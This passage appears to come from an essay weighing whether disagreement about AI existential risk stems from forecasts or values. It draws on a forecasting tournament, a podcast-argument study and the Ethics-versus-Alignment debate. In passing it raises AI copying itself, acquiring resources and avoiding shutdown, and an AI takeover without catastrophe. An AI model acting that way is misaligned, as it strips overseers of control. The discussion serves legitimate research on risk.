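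The worried and sceptical groups hardly moved towards each other on catastrophe, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public had responded to AI, not the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Both agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard and that society would respond to early warnings. Over a thousand years, the groups gave similar odds of something terrible happening, but the worried group expected it soon, while the sceptics spread the risk over centuries.

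Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The best crux for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance and would become somewhat less worried if it did not happen. Yet for a typical pair, whose forecasts differed by about 23 percentage points, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

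Other questions would push the groups further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question would not change their forecast. Sceptics generally put little weight on long theoretical arguments and wanted to see real machines doing dangerous things. They assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the many animals that died out after humans arrived. Andreessen and Yudkowsky differ in a similar way in the podcast study, where one of their root disagreements is whether arguments about existential risk include any testable claims.

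Koçak and colleagues cite this experiment as independent support. In their view, participants had ample opportunity to reveal unstated values during months of direct argument, yet their disagreement was still about forecasts and causes. But the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed about a probability, then asked them to explain that disagreement. People can estimate the chance of extinction without considering how bad it would be.

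The definition of catastrophe also kept value judgments out of the forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. Neither rule by kind guardians nor a peaceful loss of human control qualifies. One worried participant lowered their forecast of catastrophe partly because they had come to see an AI takeover without catastrophe as more likely. That lower forecast would not reassure anyone who considers such a takeover a catastrophe in itself.

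The wider list of severe outcomes includes the population falling by half and average well-being below 4 out of 10. It would still leave out a world where people were content but had lost all power.

Participants showed some signs of disagreeing about values when the questions moved away from extinction. Some said it wouldn't necessarily be bad if AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, an outcome the questions did not clearly cover. Whether humanity would survive such a merger depends partly on how "humanity" is defined, and whether the merger would be a loss depends on one's values. The experiment did not measure how many participants held each opinion.

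### A shared premise can still carry the conclusion

Value premises could be necessary to arguments about AI without explaining why people disagree, just as a house fire needs oxygen but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and the house next door did not. Suppose one person argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, that this would be terrible, and that nobody should therefore build it. An opponent replies that it probably wouldn't kill anyone. They disagree only about the forecast, but the first argument still needs the claim that the deaths would be terrible, and the opponent would have no reason to dispute the forecast if the deaths did not matter.

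Koçak and colleagues measure which premises cause disagreement, and the result depends on who is in the sample. If ten optimists and ten pessimists all think human extinction would be terrible, none of the 100 optimist-pessimist pairs disagrees about that. If five of the optimists are replaced with successionists, who reject that premise, 50 of the 100 pairs disagree about it, even though the pessimists' argument is the same.

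At least one podcast guest, Guillaume Verdon of effective accelerationism, leaned toward welcoming replacement, but probably not many others did. The models recorded a disagreement between him and Bostrom about whether risk estimates are a reason to act. The study's catalogue would not show how many other guests welcome replacement, because it groups arguments by the causes and effects they describe, regardless of whether the speaker likes the outcome.

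Guests also left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, the highest share of any type, compared with 32.3% of causal premises and 4.9% of forecasts. People usually leave out what they think everyone accepts. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers these premises, and to some extent it does. But if a guest never says whether human extinction would be bad, a model that fills the gap with whatever makes the argument coherent will probably add the common view that it would be. The researchers had also told the models to leave ethical beliefs out of the summaries unless the guest used them to support a claim about AI.

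Even people who agree that extinction would be terrible may have different break-even risks, because they disagree about how much better AI could make the world. The groups' final medians of 0.12% and 20% can serve as rough estimates of the risk of building superintelligence. Someone with a break-even risk of 50% would build it on either forecast, and someone with a break-even risk of 0.1% would refuse on either. The dispute between the groups affects the decision only for people whose break-even risk is between the two medians.

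Some of the sceptics may tolerate little risk. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as they would to a 25% chance. Such sceptics could support the same policies as the worried group while disagreeing with them about nearly every forecast.

### Disputes about which harms come first

Experts can also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Other researchers who study AI's harms criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people.

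Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the two camps Ethics and Alignment, but warn that both are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. They think the camps differ mainly in how likely they consider AI that nobody can control. But they argue that the camps' values also differ, whatever probabilities each assigns. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research prioritizes those who already bear most of society's burdens, such as people denied a job or a loan by biased software.

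This argument is about the two literatures and doesn't measure anyone's opinions, but it points to a kind of dispute that the podcast study tends to leave out. The models left out differences of emphasis, since one person can consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and that biased software is harmful now. Even a conflict over priorities that the models marked could be excluded at the next step. For example, they paired AI researcher Andrew Ng's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from job losses with economist Paul Krugman's view that automation is no worse a threat than before. They found no pair of contradictory premises, because Ng's argument was about which problems deserve attention.

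A government with a fixed budget for AI safety, however, has to decide what to emphasize. Two officials with identical forecasts could divide the money very differently if one considered expected deaths over the next century and the other considered who is suffering today.

### Whether values shape forecasts

Values might also influence forecasts. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what we want to believe. An engineer who loves building AI would prefer the risk to be small, while a campaigner who gave up a career to warn people would prefer not to have been wrong. Someone who finds extinction especially horrifying might also think it more likely than the evidence suggests. If such effects are common, some of the disagreements that the models labelled as being about forecasts began as differences in what people want, and the 11% figure understates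 the role of values.

Neither team tested this. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason why thoughtful people converged so little after arguing for so long. But people who start from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes could also fail to converge without wishful thinking. Each group of participants would also learn a lot from hearing that its own peers had changed their minds. This could reflect loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely reflects a reasonable belief that those peers had found new evidence.

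The podcast study's results are more suggestive. Across all AI topics, and after adjusting for which topics they discussed, industry leaders had about 43% lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one. For technical staff in industry, the odds were about 55% lower. We would expect this if people avoid thinking badly of their own work, but also if optimists are more likely to join AI companies, if engineers know something that academics don't, or if executives are more careful about what they say in public. Experts also disagree about whether AI companies gain from talk of existential risk, so it is unclear which opinion suits a company best.

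A better test would change what people stand to gain while keeping the evidence the same. Researchers could compare the forecasts of AI company employees before and after they sell their shares. They could also give people two equally good arguments, one that AI is dangerous and one that it is safe, and see whether those who want AI development to go ahead find more faults in the argument that it is dangerous.
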